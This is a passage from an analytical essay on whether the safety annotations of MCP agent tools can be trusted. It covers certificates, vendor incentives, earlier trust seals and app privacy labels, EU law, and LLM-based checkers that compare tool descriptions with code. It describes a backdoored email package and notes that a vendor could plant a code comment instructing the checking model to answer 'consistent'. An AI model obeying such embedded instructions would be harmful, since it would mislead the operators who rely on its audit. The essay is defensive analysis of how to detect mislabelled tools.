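  "labelDefinitions": "OpenAI plugin guidelines, as of 1 November 2026",
  "evidence": "Read the source code and all libraries; ran 40 test calls",
  "issuer": "Example Audits Ltd",
  "expires": "2027-03-01",
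  "revocationList": "revoked.audits.example"
}
```

A certificate's subject needs to include a fingerprint as well as the tool's name. A certificate that named only "postmark-mcp" would still have applied after version 1.0.16 introduced the backdoor. Including the fingerprint of the 1.0.15 file would have limited the certificate to that version. For a remote service, the issuer can give only the address and a fingerprint of the declaration, so the certificate covers the code that ran on the day of the examination. After that, it relies on the vendor's word that the code hasn't changed.

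The certificate should name and date the label definitions it uses, because MCP, OpenAI and Anthropic define "destructive" differently. Otherwise, two people could read the same certificate and expect different behaviour. The evidence field shows an operator whether the issuer read the code or only the description. The issuer should also sign the whole document, or a vendor could write its own.

An expiry date limits how long a certificate can stay wrong unnoticed. Suppose a vendor changes a remote service at a random time, and the issuer examines the service again only when its certificate expires. With 90-day certificates, the change goes unexamined for 45 days on average, and an issuer with 200 services must do about 811 examinations a year. With 30-day certificates, the average delay falls to 15 days, but the number of examinations rises to about 2,433. Few issuers could read the code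 that often, so shorter certificates would probably rest on weaker evidence.

The marketplaces' current labels provide only some of this information:

| Part of a certificate | Listing in OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's Verified label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact subject | The stored tool definitions and the server's address, but not its code | A named connector, with no version |
| Label definitions | Published, but revised during 2026 | Published as brief rules |
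| Evidence examined | A general account of the review | A functional test of each tool |
| Issuer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Expiry date | None, although OpenAI keeps rechecking the definitions | None |
| Revocation | Removal from the directory | Removal from the directory |

OpenAI comes closer to keeping an approval valid when a tool changes, because it ties each listing to specific definitions and updates them through its own checks. Anthropic warns that the developer of a Verified connector can change its tools after the review. It advises users to watch for unexpected changes in a tool's behavior, but these are hard to notice if the tool starts secretly sending copies of emails. Neither company presents its listing as proof that the annotations are true.

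Removing a server from a directory is also a weak form of revocation. Users can add any connector to Claude by its address, so anyone who has a server's address can still connect to it after Anthropic removes it from the directory. Deleting a package has a similar limit. When Koi contacted the developer of `postmark-mcp`, he deleted the package from npm, but the installed copies kept forwarding email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database that software can query, identified the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. OSV published the entry on 26 September, nine days after the date ThaiCERT gives for that version's release. A client that checked such a database each time it started a server could have refused to run the installed copies from then on.

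## What gives a vendor reason to label a tool truthfully?

Revoking a certificate helps only after someone notices that a label is false. Vendors would write fewer false labels if they expected to lose more from one than they gained.

Vendors have something to gain from a false label. A tool that skips confirmation prompts feels quicker than a competitor that interrupts the user on every call, and an agent like Prudentia may choose it more often. The vendor of `format_agenda` also gains more appointments to copy from those extra calls.

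### What a false label costs the vendor

Write G for the extra income a false label brings in a year, p for the chance that someone discovers it in that year, and L for what discovery would cost the vendor. Ignoring conscience, lying pays if

G > p × L

A hypothetical small vendor earns $10,000 a year from `format_agenda`, and an honest label would cost it $2,000 of that because some users dislike the prompts. If the vendor would lose all $10,000 when caught, lying pays as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%. A large software company with the same tool might lose $1 million in other contracts, so for that company lying pays only if the chance is below 0.2%.

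The main problem is that p can be small. If a "read-only" tool deletes a meeting, the user will probably notice and complain. But if it copies the meeting to another server, the user sees nothing, so even a large penalty deters little. L can be small too. A developer with nothing else under the same name loses little by deleting the package, as the developer of `postmark-mcp` did. Identity checks like OpenAI's help because they make it harder to come back under a new name.

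The same calculation applies to careless labeling. Suppose an honest vendor would need a day and $600 to trace what every library in the tool does. There is a 10% chance that the current label is wrong and, if it is, a 5% chance that anyone would discover the error within the year. By checking, the small vendor avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.05 × $10,000, or $50, so it has no financial reason to check. The large company avoids an expected loss of $5,000 and should check. Penalties can therefore make vendors more careful as well as more honest, but mainly vendors with a lot to lose.

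### Who applies for a certificate?

Certification could raise p, since someone other than the vendor examines the label. But a certificate's value depends on which vendors ask for one. Economists call it adverse selection when people in a market know something about themselves that the other side can't see, and those with the worst hidden qualities are the most eager to take part. Bad drivers, for instance, have more reason than good drivers to want extra car insurance.

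Here is an invented example. A review passes 95% of correctly labelled tools and 20% of mislabelled ones, and 1,000 tools apply.

| | 10% of applicants mislabelled | 30% of applicants mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled tools that pass | 855 of 900 | 665 of 700 |
| Mislabelled tools that pass | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| Share of certified tools that are mislabelled | 2.3% | 8.3% |

If q is the share of applicants with a false label, the bottom row is

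0.20q / (0.20q + 0.95(1 − q))

The reviewers are equally good in both columns, but a certified tool in the second is more than three times as likely to have a false label. To judge how much to trust a certificate, an operator needs some idea of which vendors applied, as well as how strict the review is.

Certified tools can even be more likely to be mislabelled than the rest. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 tools, 100 are mislabelled. Most honest vendors don't think the certificate is worth the trouble, so they submit only 90 of the 900 correctly labelled tools. Vendors with something to hide are keener to get it and submit 60 of the 100 mislabelled ones. The same review, which passes 95% of correctly labelled tools and 20% of mislabelled ones, then certifies about 86 of the former and 12 of the latter. About 12% of certified tools have a false label, compared with just under 10% of the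 rest. With these pass rates, certified tools are more often mislabelled than the rest whenever vendors of mislabelled tools are more than 4.75 times as likely to apply as honest vendors (0.95 / 0.20).

### Trust seals on websites

Something like this seems to have happened to the privacy seals that websites began displaying in the late 1990s. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined the two best-known issuers, TRUSTe and the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments of their practices. BBBOnLine looked at applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

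Edelman measured how sites actually behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites against the issuers' membership lists.

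| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This could be because TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which can fail more tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email forms, and those with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

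However, some of the 50 sites may have kept every promise they made to TRUSTe, because its rules didn't restrict how much email a site sent or what software it offered. The study therefore didn't quite measure dishonesty. Those sites would still have disappointed users who took the seal to mean that a site was safe. An operator who treats Anthropic's functional test as evidence that a connector keeps data private is making much the same mistake. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The 5.4% figure covers only TRUSTe's popular members. Among all 1,554 members in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

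TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of the study came out. It replied that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every site it certified had first needed to change its policies, practices or website. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because whether a 12% failure rate is strict depends on how many applicants deserved to fail. TRUSTe's treatment of existing members looks more clearly lax. By Edelman's account, it had revoked two certifications in ten years and had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

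Edelman suspected that a seal becomes less reliable as it becomes better known. Its first members are respectable, users learn to trust it, and less respectable sites then join to benefit from its reputation. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this pattern. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in 2006. But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in the 1990s and judged them by their later conduct, so the early figures are rough.

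The evidence for BBBOnLine's good result is weaker than the evidence for TRUSTe's bad one. It rests on three untrustworthy sites, and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. In the comparison limited to sites with forms or downloads, the published estimate is in the opposite direction. The stricter programme clearly stayed small. BBBOnLine reported issuing only 631 privacy seals in total, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

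Adverse selection should be weaker for agent tool directories than it was for website seals. A shop could do without a seal, but a vendor that wants ChatGPT or Claude users to find its tool has a strong reason to seek a directory listing, whether its labels are true or false. The problem should be weaker still for Anthropic's Verified label, because vendors can't apply for it, though a dishonest vendor can still try to make its connector look useful enough for Anthropic to pick. A certificate that vendors requested from an outside auditor to stand out from their competitors would be more like the old seals.

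### Privacy labels on iPhone apps

App privacy labels are a nearer relative of MCP annotations. Since December 2020, Apple's App Store has shown a structured summary of the data each app collects and the purposes it serves. Developers fill it in, and Apple has stated that it does not verify their answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, compared the labels with what apps did:

1. They collected 366,685 apps and looked for those whose code could request sensitive data from the phone, or whose label disagreed with their privacy policy. From these they chose 6,332 to run.
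2. They ran each app for three minutes on a jailbroken iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed, while a program tapped and swiped through the screens.
3. They recorded the data that the app requested from the phone and intercepted what it sent over the internet. If the phone's advertising ID appeared in both, the app had collected it.
4. They used a trained classifier to infer the purpose of each transfer, such as advertising, and compared the data and purposes with the label.

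Of the 5,102 apps that ran properly, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match their behaviour. The most common fault, in 3,281 apps, was sending data that the label left out. The labels of 1,628 apps gave the wrong purpose for some data, and those of 677 gave only some of the purposes. Many apps had more than one of these faults.

Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose apps that were likely to handle sensitive data, so their finding doesn't show that two-thirds of the whole App Store had false labels. Within the group they chose, the true figure may be higher. In a check against apps that people had explored by hand, 89% of the mismatches that the software reported were real, but it found only about 61% of those that existed. It often couldn't get past a login screen.

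Many of the faults probably began with someone other than the app's developer. Developers build apps with ready-made components from advertising and analytics companies, and Apple holds the developers responsible for whatever those components collect. Eighteen of the 30 most popular components came with advice on filling in the label. Xiao and colleagues compared that advice with the data the components sent and found 14 of the 18 guides incomplete, wrong or vague. Flurry, an analytics component, collected precise location in 76 apps, but its guide omitted location, so a developer who followed it carefully would have published a false label.

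Ignorance doesn't explain all of these errors. Developers choose what extra information their apps send to OneSignal, a notification service, and one trade union's app sent it social security numbers without declaring them. The developers of 347 apps gave "app functionality" as the purpose for data that the apps used for advertising. Users object less to app functionality than to advertising, so some of these errors were convenient for the developers, though the study can't show which were deliberate.

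In 2,346 apps, the label and the privacy policy agreed, but both left out data that the app collected. Reviewers who read only these documents would not have found the omission.

Apple's privacy labels are a good comparison for honest mistakes in labeling agent tools. Like an app developer, an MCP server's developer relies on other companies' libraries and may know little about what they send. OpenAI and Anthropic check annotations for obvious mismatches, which probably catches some errors that Apple would have let through. But a false annotation can do harm faster than a false privacy label, because a client can act on `readOnlyHint` at every call, while a person may not read a privacy label before downloading an app.

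The research method also doesn't work for remote tools. Xiao and colleagues could catch apps because the apps ran on phones the researchers controlled and had to send data out from those phones. When an agent calls a remote tool, the data is supposed to go to the vendor's server, and an outsider can't see where it goes next. Researchers could repeat the study on packages that run on the user's machine, but p would stay low for remote servers.

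Harsher penalties alone could also make labels less useful. If a vendor is penalized only when a label is too permissive, its safest choice is to warn about everything. The label guide for Facebook's component said that Facebook "may" receive each kind of data, which is never false but tells a developer little. Of the 908 apps with that component, 694 didn't declare what it collected. A vendor of agent tools could similarly mark every tool as destructive. Vendors also want to avoid prompts, which pushes them the other way, but an operator can't count on the two pressures balancing.

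### Who answers for a false label?

A vendor that lists a connector with Anthropic warrants, under the directory terms, that any information it gives Anthropic will be accurate and up to date, which on a natural reading includes annotations. It also agrees to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from its software. The directory policy bars software from collecting more data than it needs, and Anthropic specifically rules out collecting extraneous conversation data, "even for logging purposes". If the vendor of `format_agenda` copied events, it would break that rule as well as mislabelling its tool.

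These promises protect Anthropic more than the people whose appointments leak. Anthropic can remove a connector at any time for any reason, but the terms don't require it to monitor connectors. An operator who wants compensation from the vendor normally needs its own contract, and a stranger's free tool rarely comes with a contract that promises anything. The website seals had the same weakness. According to Edelman, TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings.

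Consumer-protection law applies even when the user has no contract with the vendor. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can take action against companies that deceive consumers. Edelman describes how, in 2004, TRUSTe investigated complaints about a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. The New York Attorney General later sued the company, and the case revealed that Gratis had sold the names, email and street addresses, and phone numbers of 7.2 million users after promising in its privacy policy not to. Public authorities can force a company to hand over internal records, which a directory's reviewer can't do. But they pursue only a small share of offenders, and they may be unable to act against a small vendor abroad.

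A vendor accused of deception over an annotation could argue that nobody should have relied on it, since MCP treats annotations only as hints. That argument is weaker if the vendor had promised a directory that the information was accurate, and weaker still if its privacy policy or sales page repeated the claim in plain language. An operator who wants an enforceable promise should therefore ask the vendor to put "this tool sends no data to anyone" in a contract rather than rely on the annotation.

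### Does the EU's Cyber Resilience Act cover tool servers?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers some tool servers but probably not most remote ones. The Act applies to products that a company supplies commercially, and to any remote processing that the product needs and that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for.

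The European Commission published guidance on the boundaries in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that software is in scope if the user obtains it and runs it on their own side, while software that users only reach remotely is generally outside. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives the main exception, which is remote software that supports the functions of a covered product. The guidance isn't binding, and neither summary mentions MCP, but applying the rules to `format_agenda` gives roughly this:

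| How the vendor offers the tool | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A package that EU customers pay for and run themselves | Yes |
| A free open-source package that the vendor doesn't make money from | Generally not |
| A free package that users can run only if they let the vendor use their personal data for advertising | Probably |
| A remote server that agents reach over the internet | Generally not |
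| A remote server that the vendor's own calendar app needs in order to work | Yes, as part of the app |

Connecting a client to a third party's server doesn't bring that server under the Act. The Act's recitals exclude cloud services designed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer. A separate EU directive on network security does cover cloud services, but generally only those of medium-sized or larger companies. The Act is therefore most likely to miss a small vendor's remote server, whose code the operator also has the least chance of seeing.

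Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. A package already on the market by then will have to meet them only if the vendor later makes a "substantial modification". An ordinary update usually won't count, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that one might if it materially alters data flows in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee. A new crash-reporting library that uploads users' events could meet that description, and the vendor would then have to assess the package again.

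Even where the Cyber Resilience Act applies, it doesn't require annotations to be true. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, cyberresilienceact.eu's copy of the articles, lists fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing the essential security requirements, and up to €5 million or 1% for misleading an authority that has asked for information. A false `readOnlyHint` is not in itself either violation, though the hidden copying behind it might well breach the security requirements. The Act also lets consumer groups bring collective actions over infringements.

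Vendors don't yet have an official standard to follow either. In July 2026, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reported that the EU had not formally listed any harmonised standard under the Act. Until it does, vendors can't use one to gain a legal presumption that their products comply.

### Should marketplaces or independent auditors certify labels?

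Marketplace owners have powers that an outside auditor lacks. OpenAI, for example, can hold back a changed label or remove a plugin. It can also compare complaints from many users, whereas a single operator might see one odd incident and dismiss it. Vendors have to take its demands seriously because it controls access to many customers.

But a marketplace also gains from a large catalogue, and every rejection makes the catalogue smaller. The marketplace may lose little when a label turns out to be false, especially if its terms make the vendor responsible for any claims. A leak would hurt the marketplace's reputation only if someone traced it to the tool, and silent copying is hard to trace.

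An independent auditor has no directory of its own to fill with tools, and it could apply one definition of "destructive" to tools in every directory. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a strong reason to do that. A vendor might also let an auditor read a remote server's code under a confidentiality agreement, even if it would refuse to show the code to a company that could build a rival tool.

The usual objection to certification is that the vendor pays for it. Edelman argues in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that an issuer is particularly unlikely to set tough rules when it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for turning an applicant away. Charging for the examination, pass or fail, would remove part of the temptation to be lenient. But the auditor would still want repeat business, and vendors could still choose auditors known to be lenient.

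The website seals suggest that fees alone don't explain lax certification. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, both to the sites they certified, yet BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely. Edelman attributes this partly to the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation and its local evaluators. But BBBOnLine struggled to find enough sites willing to go through the process. Strict auditors of agent tools could have the same trouble unless operators or marketplaces require their certificates.

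Operators are the natural people to pay for audits, since they suffer when a label is wrong. Suppose an audit of one tool cost $20,000. Split among 200 operators, that would be $100 each, far less than any of them would spend on reading the code alone. But once the result is public, each operator would rather let the other 199 pay. A marketplace could avoid this by charging its business customers for the audits. It could also assign the auditors itself, so that vendors couldn't choose lenient ones.

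The auditors would then depend on the marketplace for work, and the marketplace would still want a large catalogue. Edelman's proposals for the website seals would help. He suggests holding certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care and requiring them to publish the complaints they receive. Liability would give a marketplace a direct financial reason to hire auditors who find false labels. Published complaints would let operators see how often the marketplace had ignored a warning.

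## Can a declaration be checked against the source code?

An auditor certifying `format_agenda` as read-only can check that label against the code if the vendor distributes the tool as a package or shares its server code in confidence. Software could make the same comparison for thousands of tools. In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues described this as something for the future, but within months two other groups had tried it on a large scale. Their checkers catch many false descriptions but are much less reliable for confirming that a label is true.

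### Why every checker has blind spots

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any such software can do. It concerns what programs do when they run, rather than what their text looks like. If some programs have a behavioral property, such as "never changes anything", and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

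A contrived tool shows why. Let P be any program that only calculates, and suppose a vendor publishes this:

```python
def list_events(day):
    run(P)              # a calculation with no side effects
    delete_events(day)
```

The tool deletes events if P finishes and is read-only if P never does. A checker that was right about every tool like this one could therefore work out whether any given program will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

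Few calendar tools contain code this awkward, and a checker could be right about nearly all of them. But it needs a policy for the ones it can't settle. It can pass them and sometimes miss a fault, flag them and sometimes raise a false alarm, or decline to answer. *SkillConsist* (2026) describes a checker for agent skills that returns "unknown" when the evidence about a declaration is incomplete. An operator can treat that answer like a missing label and keep the confirmation prompt.

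On an open market, a dishonest vendor can deliberately write code that is difficult to analyse, so the hard cases won't turn up at random. For instance, the vendor can have the tool download part of its program after it starts.

### Refuting a label is easier than confirming it

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as looking up a user's profile. Its code fetches the name and email address from a database and then updates the record of when that user was last active. If the vendor had labelled this tool read-only, an auditor who found the update command could reject the label without reading further.

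Confirming the label takes far more work, because the auditor has to rule out a write everywhere. A function that makes ten independent yes-or-no choices in a row can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through it, and a write might occur on only one of them. The auditor also has to examine every library the tool uses, and every library those libraries use. Outside services are even harder to check, because their code is usually hidden. A tool that requests a forecast from a web service may contain no write of its own, but the service could store the request.

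Code that writes data disproves a "read-only" label only if the tool can run that code. Many packages include functions that no tool calls. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about skills, that a mismatch found by reading the files is only a potential problem until someone knows whether the agent will encounter it. A checker that reads code without running it will therefore report some mismatches that never affect what the tool does.

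### Seven ways to misdescribe a file search

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these mismatches. It treats a tool's name, input schema and description as a single declaration, because these are what the model reads when it chooses a tool.

Write Φ for what a tool is for and Ψ for the effects it has on its surroundings. Each has a claimed version, which a reader would gather from the declaration, and an actual version, which comes from the code. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if

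(Φ_claimed ≠ Φ_actual) or (Ψ_actual ⊈ Ψ_claimed)

The tool's declared purpose has to match its code exactly. The declared effects only have to include all the real ones, so a description may list a file write that never happens. This suits safety labels, where an error on the cautious side can't cause a leak.

Shi and colleagues divide the inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate all of them with a tool that searches for files:

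| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
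| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query |

Only some of these would make a safety label false. If the vendor had also set `readOnlyHint: true`, the deletion and the permission change would contradict it. `format_agenda` leaks appointments, which is an example of the data leakage in the last row. An overclaiming tool that searches fewer places than described will annoy the user, but it normally doesn't put anyone's data at risk.

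A missing function can be dangerous when it is a safeguard. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool that was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders straight to the exchange. Another tool was described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploaded the file to an outside service. The researchers don't assume that such developers meant to deceive anyone, because a description can also go out of date when the code changes.

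### From a tool to a verdict

Their checker, DCIChecker, reads Python code without running it:

1. It searches a project for four common ways of registering an MCP tool and extracts each tool's declaration. If the developer gave no explicit description, it uses the comment at the top of the function, as MCP's Python kit does.
2. It collects the tool's main function and the functions from the same project that it calls, down to three levels.
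3. It lists sensitive calls, such as network requests and file deletions, with details like the web address where it can work them out.
4. It gives the declaration and this bundle of code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judges whether they match and, if not, chooses a subtype.

The three-level limit misses little of a project's own code. In a test on 9,975 tools, the chain of calls within the project ended by the second level for about 85% of them. Only 4.7% of the calls leading on from the third level went to more of the project's own functions.

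However, 43.3% of those calls went to outside libraries, whose code DCIChecker doesn't follow. Suppose the vendor of `format_agenda` adds a crash-reporting library that uploads events. DCIChecker might classify the call as sensitive, or the model might infer the upload from the library's name, but the bundle would not include the line that uploads the events. DCIChecker also skips some libraries as harmless, including Python's built-in logging module, which a developer can configure to send messages to a web server.

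A check can miss a tool that is registered in an unusual way, whether or not its developer intended that. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identifies 56 patterns for defining tools across seven programming languages, while DCIChecker recognises only four, all in Python. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool extractor against a fuller list of the tools in 40 code repositories. It missed 131 of the 319 destructive tools, often because developers had registered them through wrappers or generated them from tables.

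### The wording of the question changes the answer

Language models tend to agree with whatever a question seems to assume. To reduce this bias, DCIChecker asks the model about each tool twice. The direct prompt gives it the role of a specialist in finding descriptions that match their code, and the reverse prompt makes it a specialist in finding ones that don't. If both prompts produce the same verdict, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and tells it to decide as an impartial arbitrator, looking at the code and description independently before reading either argument.

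Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 real tools. Two of them checked each tool by hand, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. They found 197 tools with a mismatch and 203 without. The published percentages translate into these counts:

| Method | Mismatches caught, of 197 | False alarms, of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 93 | 4 |
| Reverse prompt only | 197 | 53 |
| Both prompts, with arbitration | 192 | 8 |

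Every row used the same model, code and descriptions. Changing only the question raised the share of mismatches the model caught from less than half to all of them, but it also added 49 false alarms. A yes from a model asked "Does this label match the code?" is therefore weak evidence that it does. The two prompts gave different answers for 153 of the 400 tools, so more than a third of the verdicts were decided by arbitration.

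### How common are mismatches?

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. It could not audit 2,170 of them because they had no description. Of the remaining 17,030, it flagged 1,907 (11.2%). The paper's headline figure of 9.93% is the share of all 19,200 tools. The flagged tools belonged to 775 servers, 35% of those in the study.

Overclaiming was the most common fault, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of those audited. This second figure is more relevant to a safety label, but it is probably too low because each case is counted only under its main subtype. The trading tool, for example, both overclaims a safeguard and makes an undeclared change, but it can count toward only one of the two totals.

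The faults tend to cluster on the same servers. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools contain 60% of all cases, and on servers with more than one flagged tool, about two-thirds of the cases share that server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat habits and templates from one tool to the next. An auditor with little time should therefore check a server's other tools as soon as one fails.

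### How many mismatches does it miss?

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker has a recall of 97.46%, meaning that it found that share of the real mismatches among 400 tools that people checked by hand. This figure doesn't carry over to MCP servers in general. The researchers picked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full audit it flagged only about one tool in nine. The sample therefore contains far too few passed tools, which are the ones where DCIChecker could have missed a mismatch.

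Weighting each half of the sample by its real size corrects for this. Shi and colleagues don't make this correction, so the estimates below are not theirs.

| | Flagged tools | Unflagged tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the full audit | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Inconsistent in the hand-checked sample | 192 of 200 (96%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
| Estimated number inconsistent in the full audit | 1,831 | 378 |

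Recall is the share of all inconsistent tools that are in the flagged column:

1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

The true prevalence is the share of audited tools that are inconsistent, flagged or not:

(1,831 + 378) / 17,030 ≈ 13%

DCIChecker probably misses about one mismatch in six, whereas the published figure suggests one in forty. This correction is very uncertain because it rests on only five missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for five in 200 is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put recall between 68% and 94% and prevalence between about 11.5% and 16%.

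Even at 83%, the checker would be a useful filter. An operator who installed only the tools it passed would cut the share of tools with a mismatch from about 13% to 2.5%. An agent with 40 such tools would still have, on average, one tool with a mismatch.

These rates are for tools whose developers weren't trying to get past DCIChecker. A dishonest vendor could run a similar checker privately and rewrite the code until it passed. The vendor could also add a code comment instructing the model to return "consistent", and the prompts that Shi and colleagues publish contain no warning about this. When Yao and colleagues used models to read server code in their own study, they told the models to treat the code as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside it. This is a sensible precaution but not a complete defence.

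### A second checker and a different declaration

MCPDiFF, Li and colleagues' checker, compares whole servers with their documentation. It traces the functions in a server's code, then uses a language model to summarise what they do and what the README and manifest files say. It turns both sets of summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures what share of the code's features have a close match in the documentation. If a README covers seven of a server's ten features, the match is 70%.

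| Match | Share of the code's features in the documentation | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 5,303 |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Rare | Below 40% | 314 |

The bottom two rows make up nearly 14% of the 10,240 servers. This is close to the corrected prevalence from DCIChecker's audit, but only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. MCPDiFF scores servers rather than tools, and by design it excludes overclaiming, the most common fault in DCIChecker's audit.

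Li and colleagues also examine documentation, which the agent may never read. In their example, the documentation for `longport-mcp`, a server for a financial trading service, doesn't mention its functions for submitting and cancelling orders. This could easily mislead a person deciding whether to install the server. But if the server lists a tool called `submit_order` with an accurate description, the agent will see it. A README that omits a function is therefore weaker evidence of a false label than a tool description that omits a side effect.

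Match rates varied by popularity and marketplace. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 3.5% had a rare match, while none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars did. But only four of those 19 had a full match, compared with more than half of the least popular group, perhaps because popular projects have more functions to leave out. Partial and rare matches together made up 22% of servers from mcpmarket, 14% from Smithery and 11% from MCP World.

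Shi and colleagues compared DCIChecker with MCPDiFF, which they had to rebuild from its published description, and with four security scanners. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield check MCP servers for risks, while Semgrep and Bandit check ordinary code for flaws. The researchers used the 197 real mismatches and 280 artificial ones, 40 for each subtype. A language model created the artificial mismatches by altering consistent tools, and a person chose the best version.

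| Checker | Real mismatches caught, of 197 | Artificial mismatches caught, of 280 |
|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 192 | 263 |
| MCPDiFF (rebuilt) | 90 | 112 |
| Agent Scan | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | 21 | 8 |
| Semgrep | 5 | 12 |

The middle column heavily favours DCIChecker because the researchers drew the real tools from its own results. It had already flagged 192 of the 197 mismatches. The artificial set is fairer, although it follows the taxonomy that DCIChecker's prompts use. On that set, MCPDiFF caught 38 of 40 data leaks but only 11 of 40 overclaims, as its design would predict. DCIChecker caught every leak and had most trouble with ambiguous descriptions, missing 14 of 40. The comparison counts only mismatches caught, so it doesn't show which of the other checkers raised more false alarms. Still, it shows that a clean result from an ordinary security scanner, which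 wasn't built to check descriptions, is poor evidence that a description is true.

### A good description can still be false

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether descriptions are useful to a model. They searched 10,831 MCP servers for 18 kinds of defect, grouped under accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. They found that 73% of the servers had repeated tool names, 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for a parameter, and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returns. They think developers tend to write the code first and the description last.

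They also altered tool descriptions and measured how often a model chose the tool. Defects in accuracy and in the description of a tool's function affected the choice most. When several servers did the same job, the model chose one whose description met their standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

This gives vendors more reason to write clearly than to write truthfully. A polished description of a function that doesn't exist could be chosen just as often, at least until the tool fails. That might help explain why overclaiming is so common, although neither study tested the connection.

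### Are MCP annotations true?

DCIChecker's audit doesn't answer this question because it covers only public Python code and doesn't check MCP's annotations. A tool's description can be accurate while its `readOnlyHint` is false, or the reverse.

No published study seems to have measured how often annotations in general are true, but researchers have counted how often vendors supply them. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started servers from a random sample of the MCP Registry and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that 74% of 98,291 tools on remote servers had at least one. But a single publisher supplied 44,227 of the 98,291 tools (45%) and had set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. When so many tools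 follow one publisher's practice, an annotation is weak evidence that anybody considered the particular tool. Trofimov and Novikov note that they measured what servers declare and not how they behave.

The closest we have to an accuracy figure comes from a study by Yao and colleagues, which mainly examined whether a person gets to approve destructive calls. They drew 366 tools from a sample of 1,000 repositories in the MCP Registry. Two models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, classified each tool as destructive or not based on its code, and a third model settled disagreements. In total, 269 tools were classified as destructive.

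Yao and colleagues then asked what would happen if every client prompted the user unless a tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive. After weighting, 5.4% of the combinations of client and destructive tool would still run without approval, because the tool was annotated as safe and the server didn't ask for confirmation itself. Since every client would follow the same rule, roughly one destructive tool in 19 had a falsely reassuring annotation. Adding the destructive tools that the first search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

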